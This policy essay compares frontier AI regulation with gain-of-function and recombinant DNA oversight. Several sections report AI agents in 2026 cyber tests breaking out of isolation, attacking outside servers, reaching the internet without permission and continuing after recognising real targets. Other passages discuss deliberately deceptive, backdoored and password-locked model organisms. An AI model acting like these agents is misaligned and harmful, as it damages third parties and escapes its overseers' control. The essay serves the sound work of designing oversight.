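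From January 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in Illinois. The statement includes details such as the company's owners and a contact for officials. This is registration rather than licensing, because the agency doesn't judge the model.

From January 2028, each large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, responds to the danger, protects unreleased weights, and manages risks from using models internally. Every year an independent auditor checks whether the company has complied. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result.

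The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the company may make auditors work on its premises and restrict their note-taking. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

Companies that skip the audit, break their own framework or fail to report a serious incident face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.6 percent of that revenue, and for the largest developers the share is far smaller. A bad audit report does not stop a company from training or releasing a model, so much of the pressure would have to come from publicity.

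#### What counts as an incident

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to produce it.

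OpenAI therefore probably would not have had to report the July break-in under this law. If nobody was hurt and the damage stayed below $1 billion, the duty to report would depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and whether the test was designed to make them do so. A law that relies on learning from accidents should require companies to report those that nearly became disasters. Kolt and colleagues' proposal would have covered the break-in more clearly because it includes cybersecurity incidents and near misses.

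Widening the definition would not be simple. Khan points out that Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents, and that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. She also notes that developers can't observe incidents involving models whose weights they have published.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

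In September 2026 the state added two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. According to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) page, the agency must consider their technical expertise and their independence from the companies they assess. It must also develop procedures for suspending or removing organisations that misrepresent their work, have conflicts of interest or prove incompetent. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

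SB 813 doesn't require any developer to hire one of these organisations. An early version offered a strong incentive to do so. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that a company would have been immune from civil lawsuits over harm caused by a model that an approved private body had certified. Under the final law, a court can consider an audit but doesn't have to treat it as decisive. The change is safer for the public because a mistaken certificate would not protect the company, but it gives companies less reason to volunteer for an audit.

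New York's RAISE Act also relies on disclosure. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups it with laws that generally require developers to assess their models' risks, explain how they manage those risks and report incidents. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because frontier developers will offer their models in all of them. Congress could still override that standard. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own, but only if the federal law also required independent audits and was at least roughly as strict.

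### The federal order and the White House accord

Federal measures require less. In early June 2026, the White House issued an executive order on *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Khan says the order focuses on voluntary preclearance, in which a company can choose to have the government look at a model before release.

On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that fails an audit faces no legal penalty under the accord.

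Trump also said he would name someone to oversee the accord, and Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026) reports that on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force". Appointing an overseer does not make the accord legally binding.

### What makes compliance systems work

Mitch and colleagues studied seven American systems that make organisations protect dangerous materials or sensitive data, in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They concluded that such systems need a capable overseer, clear requirements, a way to check compliance and a way to enforce it. When one of these was weak, fewer organisations complied.

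Their clearest evidence comes from two cases in which audits found security gaps that self-assessment had left in place. Officials enforcing HIPAA, the federal law that protects medical records, at first relied mainly on organisations to assess themselves. When they began auditing a sample, they found that many organisations lacked basic safeguards. The Department of Defense also let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. Audits in 2019 found contractors without basic protections such as multifactor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login. The department now requires many contractors to pass an independent assessment. These cases are good evidence for the Illinois audit and a reason to doubt any system in which AI companies only report on themselves.

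Audits can also fail. Researchers found that some of the scanning tools used to certify companies that handle payment cards missed known weaknesses, so companies with serious security holes received certificates. The number of HIPAA investigators fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, to as few as 60 at one point, while complaints and breaches rose. An AI law would need enough qualified auditors, who may be hard to find outside AI companies. Illinois will at least charge large developers for the cost of running its system.

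The Illinois system looks weakest in its requirements, because each company writes the framework that its auditor will check. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best, Anthropic's, scored 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development, which makes it hard for an auditor to show that a company broke its commitments.

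The scores are partly subjective and measure what companies wrote, not what they did. Companies could also improve their frameworks, since one that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent. But unless the state or the auditors demand more precise commitments, a company could pass its audit with a weak plan.

The RAND study by Mitch and colleagues doesn't show that audits work better than prior approval. Some of the systems it examined use both. Nuclear plants need a licence to operate and face inspections afterwards, and cloud companies need authorisation before they can serve federal agencies. The researchers also had too little public data to say which approach produced the best security.

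### Harms that an audit can't undo

Supporters of prior review reply that an audit may come too late. Khan makes this point about OpenAI's blueprint, which relies partly on liability for severe harm. A lawsuit after a biological attack or a loss of control would not undo the harm.

The same problem arises before release. Illinois will require only one audit a year, so a company in OpenAI's position could have an accident, repair its defences and restart training before an auditor arrived. Illinois also requires summaries of the risks from internal use, usually every three months, but gives officials no power to halt a training run on the basis of those summaries.

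Stelling and colleagues explain why learning from accidents may work poorly for AI. Industries such as aviation improved by studying crashes, but some AI harms could be global or irreversible. Models may also gain abilities faster than developers can build safeguards, and may hide those abilities during tests. An auditor relying on those tests would then have misleading evidence, as would a licensing board relying on tests of earlier models.

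Audits are most useful against problems that build up or recur, and that society can survive while it corrects them. For example, a company may neglect its security, ignore warnings from staff or quietly weaken its safety promises. A board that approved a training plan in January would not notice any of this in June unless it kept checking. Investigators can also learn from accidents that nobody predicted, as METR did.

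Prior review is most useful when someone can foresee a disaster and even one would be unacceptable. Examples include an experiment meant to produce a model that evades control and a training run that would produce weights a foreign government could easily steal. A reviewer can see that a team has no way to contain a model without predicting everything the model will do.

Opponents of licensing are right that a board might not foresee an irreversible harm that happens during training, but an audit would not prevent it either. General precautions, such as limiting a model's internet access during training, could help even when nobody knows exactly what might go wrong. A government could check those precautions beforehand without forecasting the model's abilities.

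### Approving the security plan and auditing the rest

One option in RAND's study, called Securing Advanced Frontier Environment—AI (SAFE-AI), would have Congress create an AI Safety and Security Institute in the Commerce Department. Developers of high-risk models would register the models and assess the risks themselves, and the institute would place each model in a tier based on the computing power used to train it. The developer would then submit a security plan for the institute to review, approve and inspect.

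After approval, the institute would rely on audits, incident reports and quarterly risk reports. Government teams would also try to break into the developer's systems. The institute could order a company to correct a problem, fine it, make its failure public or suspend its operations. These measures are much stronger than the Illinois penalties.

The prior decision in SAFE-AI concerns things an inspector can examine, such as who can access the weights and how the company would detect a theft. Officials would not have to decide whether a future model's benefits justified its risks. Mitch and colleagues expect the plan to provide the most security of the options they compare, but also to burden industry the most. They present it as an illustration and say the choice among options should depend largely on how dangerous policymakers think frontier AI is.

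SAFE-AI is mainly meant to prevent theft, misuse and compromise of models. To cover accidents like the one in July, its reviewers would also have to treat the model itself as a possible intruder and assess what it could reach if it tried to escape.

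## Which AI experiments resemble gain-of-function research

A board that reviewed dangerous AI experiments one by one would need a rule for deciding which to examine. Nobody has settled on one, though the comparison with gain-of-function research is several years old. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applied the term to training an AI system to be harmful in order to learn about its limits and risks. It warned that researchers might uncover abilities much worse than they expected, and concluded that such work may be prudent only with strict safety procedures, oversight and responsible sharing of results.

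That description is too broad to serve as a rule, because it would cover both a student who trains a small chatbot to lie and a company that trains its best model to attack power stations.

### Four kinds of work that might need review

Model organisms are the usual comparison, but they vary widely. *Three types of model organism*, a post on an online AI safety forum, sorts them by purpose. Worst-case model organisms make a problem as hard as possible in order to test a safety method. For example, a "password-locked" model hides an ability until someone enters the password, so researchers can check whether their tests find it. Natural model organisms come from realistic changes to ordinary training and show how a fault might arise by accident. For constructed model organisms, researchers train in a fault directly, such as scheming towards a goal, even though no company would train a product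 that way.

The post compares only constructed model organisms to gain-of-function research. A commenter objected that researchers build worst-case model organisms the same way, by training directly for the property they want to study. For a reviewer, the objection is right, because why researchers built a model doesn't change what it could do if someone stole it.

Natural model organisms raise a different difficulty because researchers may not know what they are about to make. In an experiment described by Quanta Magazine (2025), researchers fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a small set of examples) on insecure computer code. The examples contained no hostile opinions, yet the model began to express some, including that AI should enslave humans. If a review board had asked beforehand what the experiment would produce, the team could honestly have said that the model would write worse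 code.

Researchers may also train a model in a harmful skill, such as breaking into computers, to measure how capable it could become. This is the closest parallel to making a bird flu virus that spreads between ferrets, because the team ends up with something more dangerous than it started with. Capability tests with safeguards switched off are different because testers measure what a model can already do and don't retrain it. The last possible parallel is ordinary capability training.

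| Kind of work | What it creates | How it could spread | Who learns from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model organism | A model with a chosen fault, often a small one | Others can copy the weights or repeat a published method | Mainly safety researchers |
| Training towards a harmful skill | A model that is better at causing a particular harm | Thieves could copy the weights, and the model could act on systems it can reach | The developer, and any government or testing partner it informs |
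| Test with safeguards off | No new model, but a running one with fewer restraints | The model could act on systems it can reach | The developer and outside testers, who use the results to choose safeguards |
| Ordinary capability training | A general-purpose model with abilities that nobody listed beforehand | As above, and the company usually plans to give customers access | The company, then its customers and rivals |

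A virus spreads from person to person on its own, but a model's weights do nothing until someone runs them on suitable computers. An escaped model organism is therefore less alarming than an escaped virus, at least while the model is small. This reasoning does not apply to a capable model that is already running and connected to tools.

### Whether the danger would exist anyway

The main argument against the comparison comes from an online discussion among people working on AI safety about whether to deliberately train misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. One participant argued that creating a new pathogen in a laboratory is a bad idea because the pathogen would probably never appear otherwise. But if giant companies were already designing deadly pathogens and putting them in the water supply, researchers would have good reason to make some too, in a desperate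 attempt to find countermeasures. On this view, AI companies are likely to produce misaligned models by default, so researchers who make one first add little risk and may learn how to stop the rest.

The argument for deliberately creating faults in AI models is strong when ordinary training might well produce the same faults. Researchers can test their detection methods on a small model that deceives its overseers. A supporter of this work pointed out that the alternative is to build systems that could cause a catastrophe if they behaved badly, without ever having checked whether they would.

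The argument is much weaker for faults that ordinary training would probably not produce. In the same discussion, the reasoning counted against building systems designed to cause extreme suffering, because the risk of an escape would outweigh anything researchers could learn. The NSABB drew a similar line in 2016 when it said funders should support only work on pathogens that could arise naturally. A review board could therefore usefully ask whether ordinary training would probably produce the fault, but the argument doesn't show that no board is needed.

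It also assumes that the experimental model is no more dangerous than the products companies are building. Another participant doubted this and expected an unconstrained misaligned model on the open internet to do far more damage than a constrained one that might be aligned. How much that matters depends on the size of the model. Supporters of the research mostly had in mind weak models overpowering weak overseers, and it is hard to see how those could threaten anyone outside the laboratory.

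Researchers can often study a harmless substitute instead. For example, a team that wants to know whether its checks would catch a model sabotaging software could train the model to insert a bug that deletes one particular file. This tests the checks without teaching the model anything dangerous. P3CO's criterion that no safer method would work equally well applies here. However, a substitute isn't always safe, because a narrow fault can spread to the rest of a model's behaviour, as it did in the experiment with insecure code.

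### How containment failed in 2026

*Is there a case for AI gain-of-function research?*, a tentative forum post, expressed doubt that AI experiments would cause accidents the way virus research might. Its example was a component that would let a model interfere with its own training. Such a component could hardly leak by mistake, because a researcher would have to insert it into another model deliberately. The post expressed more concern about malicious people using such a component and about researchers taking risks for money or academic credit.

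Accidents still happened in cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account of the July attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports breaches the company found when it reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines frontier models, describes the institute's own tests.

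| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the testers authorised | Attempts at a set of 898 hacking tasks, with fewer safeguards than in public products | Attempts to find hidden information on fictional companies' networks, without the usual filters and monitoring | Attempts to solve challenges on simulated networks, with filters off and live internet access |
| Containment they assumed | Isolated computers with no internet access, and agents that worked separately | No internet access, as the instructions told the model | Isolation from AISI's other systems, and agents that would use the internet only to fetch tools |
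| What went wrong | The agents broke through the isolation | The internet connection was open all along | The isolation held, but agents used the internet to target real people and organisations |
| What resulted | Intrusion into dozens of Hugging Face servers, with some private data taken; access to other services and to OpenAI's own research systems | Unauthorised access to three organisations; malicious software that ran on 15 real systems | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, including an attempt to put malicious code into public software; no known harm |

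Only OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment. Anthropic's environment had an open internet connection because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that ran it, and neither organisation knew about the connection until the review. AISI deliberately left internet access on to see what a capable attacker could do. An inspector could have found Anthropic's mistake by checking the connection, and could have asked AISI why its agents needed the whole internet. OpenAI's failure would have been harder to foresee because OpenAI had tested the environment's isolation and the agents used flaws nobody knew about.

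Even so, a reviewer could have asked OpenAI some useful questions beforehand, including whether its usual monitors of the models' written reasoning would be running during these tests. They were not, and OpenAI now estimates, with the benefit of hindsight, that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. AISI likewise found that errors in some of its instructions had made a task look impossible to complete without breaking the rules, although some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed. A board could require testers to give agents a safe way to stop.

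The same model can behave quite differently in different settings, so a reviewer needs to know about the setting as well as the model. After the attack, OpenAI tested the instructions and controls from its public ChatGPT product and found that they could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. In AISI's tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. AISI warns that it saw only a few events under unusual conditions and can't say how often they would happen elsewhere.

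Testers also can't rely on a model to stop when it reaches a real target. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models in Anthropic's cases, continued after recognizing in its written reasoning that the target was real. The newest model stopped by itself. Anthropic sees a hopeful pattern in this but accepts that three isolated incidents can't establish one.

#### Trouble that began in training

OpenAI traces the July attack to ordinary reinforcement learning. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. Two weeks later an agent reached the internet, which OpenAI had not allowed. Agents probed the limits of the training environment more often as one run went on, and training rewarded some of these attempts. The model that later drove the attack came partly from that run.

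A board that reviewed only dangerous experiments would have had nothing to examine in May. OpenAI was training research models it did not plan to release, and it was not trying to make them break out of anything. By the time OpenAI proposed a hacking test, the model had already learned some of the behaviors that made the test dangerous.

The account of May comes from OpenAI alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who carried out the investigation that METR reported, spent six days at OpenAI's premises and could check what the agents did around the time of the attack, but they covered only events from 26 June to 13 July.

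All these failures involved cyber tests, partly because those are the tests people searched. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed the July attack, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second outside tester found further cases at the same time as AISI. Nobody has published a comparable search of experiments with model organisms. The incidents therefore show that tests with safeguards off can hurt outsiders, but not how risky the other kinds of experiment are.

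### Whether researchers underrate their own risks

The main argument for outside review came from a forum participant who supports creating misaligned models in the laboratory and thinks the benefits easily justify most of it. The participant accepted that people probably underestimate the risks of their own work, because they become attached to it and because those who worry least are the most likely to take it up. External accountability and oversight therefore seemed reasonable to the participant, at least for work with real risks, such as fine-tuning a model to see how close it is to a dangerous ability. The participant had little reason to exaggerate the danger, and the argument applies equally to biologists.

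The 2026 incidents support the claim about researchers. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June and the staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation. OpenAI closed some security gaps in early July and then resumed its cyber tests. The attack on Hugging Face followed within days, and its scale took weeks to emerge. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) says people had previously believed only one or two agents were responsible.

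Familiarity may explain this better than commercial pressure, since testers had switched off filters and allowed internet access many times without trouble. Commercial pressure can't explain all of it, because AISI, a public body with no model to sell, also admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough.

Outsiders might not have done better. Irregular was outside Anthropic and had expertise in this kind of test, but it also wrongly believed that the environment had no internet access. An outside reviewer who receives only the plan will tend to repeat its mistakes. The case for accountability is therefore strongest if the reviewer can inspect the test environment and has the authority to stop a test when an alarm goes off.

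### The 2026 definition rewritten for AI

The table below adapts the seven outcomes in the U.S. government's July 2026 policy to illustrate how its definition could apply to AI. As with "potential DGOF" in biology, work on an AI model would need review if experts saw a non-trivial likelihood of one of the outcomes in the right-hand column and if the work could also seriously harm society.

| Outcome for a biological agent | Version for an AI model |
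|---|---|
| It becomes more harmful | The model becomes better at causing serious harm, such as by attacking computer systems |
| It disrupts immunity or a vaccine | Safeguards against the model become weaker |
| It resists treatment or escapes detection | The model resists correction or shutdown, or hides its abilities or aims |
| It becomes more stable or spreads more easily | The model can copy itself, or others can copy and run it more easily |
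| It infects new hosts or tissues | The model can operate in systems that it could not use before |
| People, animals or plants become more susceptible | People or computer systems become easier for the model to deceive or exploit |
| An extinct or eradicated agent returns | The model regains a dangerous ability or tendency that developers had removed |

#### A test of cyber capability

Suppose a company wants to run its newest model on several hundred hacking tasks. The company will switch off the usual filters and use isolated computers whose defences it has tested.

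The proposal clearly meets one half of the definition, since switching off the filters weakens the safeguards. The other half requires that the test "could" seriously harm society, but the policy doesn't specify how likely that harm has to be. If remote possibilities count, every test with the filters off needs national review, even one in which a model with no tools answers written questions about hacking. If the harm has to be reasonably likely, OpenAI's July test would have gone ahead without review, because a company in June 2026 would have said that its isolation made serious harm very unlikely.

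#### A small model organism

Suppose a university team trains a small, freely available model so that whenever a certain word appears, it lies about whether it has finished a task. The model runs on one computer with no network connection. The team wants to test whether a new monitoring method can detect the lies.

This experiment is meant to produce a model that hides something, so it meets the first half of the definition more clearly than the cyber test does. The model is too weak to hurt anyone outside the laboratory, but the policy counts hazardous information as a possible harm to society, and someone might apply the team's published method to a much larger model. A cautious university committee could refer the study for that reason, and the team could then wait 90 days or more for a national body to approve a harmless experiment.

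The policy's remedy, changing the experiment so that the dangerous result doesn't occur, would also suit this study badly, because the AI team can't remove the deception it wants to study. It can only use a weaker model, a more trivial lie or better containment. P3CO, which allowed reviewers to weigh a dangerous result against its benefits, would be a better starting point for reviewing model organisms than the policy that replaced it.

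#### What the definition misses

The rewritten definition would probably miss the insecure code experiment, because the researchers had no particular reason to expect a hostile model. It could also miss a change that seems minor to the people making it, such as giving a web browser to an agent that was safe with a calculator. The agent may no longer be safe, even though the model and the tasks are the same.

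It would be better for reviewers to judge the possible harm as if containment had already failed. AISI drew a related lesson from its own incident, that evaluators should assume a capable model may try to exceed its instructions and should limit in advance how far it can do so. Under the failed-containment rule, the cyber test would go to the board, because a frontier model with hacking tools and no filters could do serious damage if it escaped. The small lying model would not go to the board unless its training method was itself a serious hazard.

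The drawback is a much larger caseload. Anthropic alone had 141,006 test runs to review. Even if a few dozen proposals could cover them all, those proposals would far outnumber the handful of experiments reviewed under P3CO. A board could manage the load by approving a test facility and its standing conditions, then asking for a new application when a developer brought in a much more capable model or gave agents new access. Inspectors would check the facility's internet connections and monitoring instead of reading every test plan.

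This rule makes it harder to exclude ordinary training. A frontier model that practises with tools during reinforcement learning could also do serious damage if containment failed, and OpenAI's trouble started during such training. A definition wide enough to cover the events of May 2026 would also cover most frontier training, so the board would do much of the work of a licensing board.

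## Who can be made to submit, and where the work can move

A review body needs a way to make people submit their work. The RAC, P3CO and the new ITPRB could all cover a project because the government funded it or other work at the same institution. Frontier AI companies fund their training mainly with money from investors and customers, so they could ignore a rule that depends on grants.

Biology has the same gap on a smaller scale. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) finds no overarching federal law with enforceable penalties apart from the select-agent rules. It cites an estimate that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens may take place in the private sector. It is unclear how much of that research would need national review.

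### How far grant conditions stretched

Which experiments a grant covers can be unclear, even at a university that takes plenty of federal money. In October 2022 researchers at Boston University reported that they had put the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto an early strain of the COVID-19 virus. The hybrid killed 80 percent of the mice infected with it, compared with 100 percent for the early strain and none for Omicron. The NIH institute that funded the group complained that neither its grant applications nor its progress reports had described this experiment. The university replied that it had no duty to tell NIH, because NIH's money had paid for laboratory tools, not the experiment. The university's biosafety committee and Boston's public health commission had both approved the work.

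An AI rule tied to public money would invite the same argument. A company could accept a government contract for one model and argue that its riskiest training run was unrelated to the contract.

Biotechnology companies without grants had no such funding to lose, yet Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, told Congress that most of the industry had chosen to follow the Guidelines. This was probably partly because members of Congress had proposed alternatives that companies would have liked less, from a total moratorium to licences for laboratories. It probably also helped that the Guidelines became easier to follow in July 1981, when NIH exempted research with a laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80 percent of recombinant DNA studies. AI companies might be less willing to volunteer if compliance meant delaying a training run.

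The RAC relied on compulsion where it could. In 1981 two scientists proposed turning the Guidelines into a voluntary code for everyone, but a working group rejected the idea. In February 1982 the RAC voted 17 to 3 for a version of the Guidelines that stayed mandatory at institutions with NIH funding.

Companies could also change their methods to avoid the strictest rules. Yi (2025) argues in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that public health concerns partly determined who won the race to clone insulin. Genentech won with an artificial gene, which faced lighter restrictions than a gene taken from human tissue. An AI company could similarly keep a training run just below a computing threshold.

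### Why companies chose Cambridge

Cities could compel private laboratories because their public health powers applied regardless of who funded the research. In the summer of 1976 Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, halted recombinant DNA work for three months and asked a panel of residents to examine it. The ordinance that followed made the NIH Guidelines compulsory, banned experiments that needed the highest level of containment, and set up a city committee to oversee the universities' own committees (Scheffler 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*).

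Some work did move. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard scientist who feared delays in Cambridge, did important gene-cloning experiments at Porton Down, a British government laboratory. The California company Cetus expected regulation in Berkeley, so it put its recombinant DNA laboratories in neighbouring Emeryville. When Emeryville passed its own rules, Cetus stayed and hoped nobody would enforce them.

But Biogen, which Gilbert had helped to found, chose Cambridge for its American laboratory in 1980. Its advisers wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and one of its executives noted that the political fight in Cambridge was over, while nearby cities remained unpredictable. The Genetics Institute tried Somerville and then Boston, neither of which yet had an ordinance. It faced hostile public hearings in both and settled in Cambridge in 1982.

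Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees. It objected to annual permit reviews, which might have closed a plant after the company had spent millions on it. Cambridge agreed to an annual inspection instead when it revised the ordinance in 1981.

These decisions are evidence against the prediction that companies go wherever the rules are weakest. An AI company about to spend billions on a data centre might also prefer strict rules if they are predictable. However, Biogen needed its laboratory close to its scientists, whereas an AI company can keep its engineers in San Francisco and train a model on computers in another country.

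### Britain's duty to notify

Britain used a general workplace safety law to bring companies under review. The government set up the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group in 1976, and the group began with voluntary notification. Researchers at 27 centres told it about 100 experiments in 1977, according to the press report *New rules for genetic biologists*. Industry was reluctant to take part. Hansard's *Genetic Engineering and Manipulation*, a record of ministers' answers to Parliament, names six companies with which the group discussed the problem, including Glaxo, Pfizer and ICI.

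From 1 August 1978, anyone planning such an experiment had to notify both the group and the Health and Safety Executive, which enforces workplace safety law. The group gave advice, and the Executive had to make sure that experimenters had sought and followed it. An AI committee could work the same way if Congress gave an existing regulator the power to enforce its advice. The group also offered companies a confidential procedure to protect their secrets.

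The regulations took two years because they needed extensive consultation, according to a minister quoted in Hansard (1978). Shirley Williams, the education secretary, thought it premature to consider licensing laboratories before seeing how notification worked. The Scientist's *U. K. Revises Rules on Gene Engineering* notes that the 1978 rules covered only laboratory work. Five years later, companies were still reporting large-scale uses voluntarily (Hansard, 1983).

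Gilbert may still have been subject to review when he went to Porton Down, since Williams told Parliament that the laboratory notified the advisory group of all its genetic manipulation work.

### Private research under the July 2026 policy

American policy still does not stop private laboratories from doing dangerous gain-of-function research. The U.S. government accepts, in a footnote to its July 2026 policy, that it would need a new statute to stop such work by every American organisation. A group of agencies will look into laws or regulations for privately funded research.

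For now, an institution's duties depend on whether it takes any federal money for life sciences. If it does, it must check all its life-science research against the policy's definitions and report once a year any DGOF or potential DGOF research that isn't federally funded. Boston University would therefore have had to report its hybrid virus experiment if it met either definition, whether or not NIH money had paid for it.

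Beyond reporting, the policy only "strongly" encourages these institutions to develop procedures for preventing privately funded DGOF. As written, it seems to let a university use a donor's money for an experiment that no federal agency may fund. The CITI Program, which trains research staff, likewise cautions against reading the funding ban as a ban on private research.

The federal government only encourages institutions it doesn't fund to set up equivalent oversight, and warns them that failing to do so may affect their eligibility for future grants and contracts. Many AI companies would care about their eligibility for contracts.

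### Cline's patients and Fouchier's export licence

In July 1980 Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), tried gene therapy on two women with beta thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and the other in Italy. The Harvard Crimson's *UCLA to Investigate Geneticist* (1980) reported that he was still awaiting approval at the time. JTA's *Experiment in Genetic Engineering* reported that Israel's Health Ministry learned of the procedure from the press. The ministry's acting head called it an attempt to cure a patient, not an experiment to alter human genetic traits.

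UCLA asked Cline to step down temporarily as head of his division. The NIH institute that funded him found that he had broken both the rules protecting research subjects and the NIH Guidelines. It withheld $162,283 in continued support on one grant, according to the Grant Appeals Board's *GAB Decision 340*. A timeline from the National Academies describes him as barred from NIH funding, but the appeal concerned only that grant.

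Cline is the clearest example of a researcher who went abroad before reviewers at home had approved his work. He may also have gone because he needed patients with thalassaemia, which is common around the Mediterranean. The penalties hurt him because he still had a job and grants in California. A company doing the same work with its own money would have had no grants to lose.

Researchers also broke the rules without leaving the country. Yi calls the cloning of rat insulin at the University of California, San Francisco, a breach of the safety rules, and Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* covers it alongside Cline's case.

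In 2012 the Dutch government told Ron Fouchier that sending his H5N1 paper to *Science* would export sensitive technology and so required a licence under EU rules. Fouchier argued that basic research was exempt but applied under protest. He received the licence in April, and *Science* published the paper in June. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without settling whether the paper had needed a licence.

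NIH had paid for Fouchier's research, but the Dutch rule applied regardless of who paid. It also did not drive him to another country. Its weakness was that officials applied it after the experiment was finished, when they could control only where the results went.

### What a government could use to reach AI companies

Governments have at least five ways to compel an AI company that takes no grants.

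| Source of power | Whom it reaches | When it applies | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Every company the law names | Whenever the law chooses | Congress has not passed one |
| Government purchasing | Companies that want public contracts | When they bid or renew | A company can turn down the contract |
| Chips and data centres | Anyone who needs a great deal of computing | Before and during training | Small experiments, and computers abroad |
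| Export control | Anyone who sends chips, weights or technical knowledge abroad, or shares them with foreigners | At the transfer | Training at home by American staff |
| Access to a market | Anyone who sells there, wherever they trained the model | Usually at release | Models that a company keeps for itself |

Of these options, only a statute could clearly require review of a purely domestic training run. Lawmakers could also apply it to the company rather than the location of the computer, so that an American developer would need approval even for a run in another country.

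Conditions on government purchasing are the closest equivalent to grant conditions. They would work best on companies that rely heavily on government customers and would not affect a developer that sells only to the public.

Frontier training needs so many chips that they are hard to hide, and a few suppliers make the best ones. A government could require data centres to report very large training runs, much as the select-agent program makes laboratories register dangerous germs.

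Officials have already used export control to take two models offline, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. As with Fouchier's paper, they acted late, after Anthropic had trained both.

### What the EU can and can't reach

The European Union uses access to its market to regulate AI companies based elsewhere. Its AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company trained it. The duties for these models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

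The heaviest duties cover models with "systemic risk". The EU AI Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Illinois. The developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents.

The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to fix the model, restrict it or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion would be €300 million, far more than Illinois can impose.

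These powers are much weaker before release. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Companies reserve computing power in advance, so the notification can come well before training ends. But the developer doesn't have to wait for permission, and the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market.

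The exclusion is not clear-cut, because developers of models with systemic risk must also assess risks that arise from development, and under the Commission's guidelines a model's life begins with its main training run. A company that intends to sell in Europe therefore has good reason to manage risks during training and keep records of what it did. It is much more doubtful that the Commission could order the company to stop a training run.

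The Act constrains a company even less if it never intends to sell the model in Europe. The preamble excludes models used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Lawyers could argue over whether a model that writes the code for the company's next product is "essential" to it. A training run like OpenAI's in May 2026, which produced research models not meant for release, would probably fall outside the Commission's powers, even if the company sold other models in Europe.

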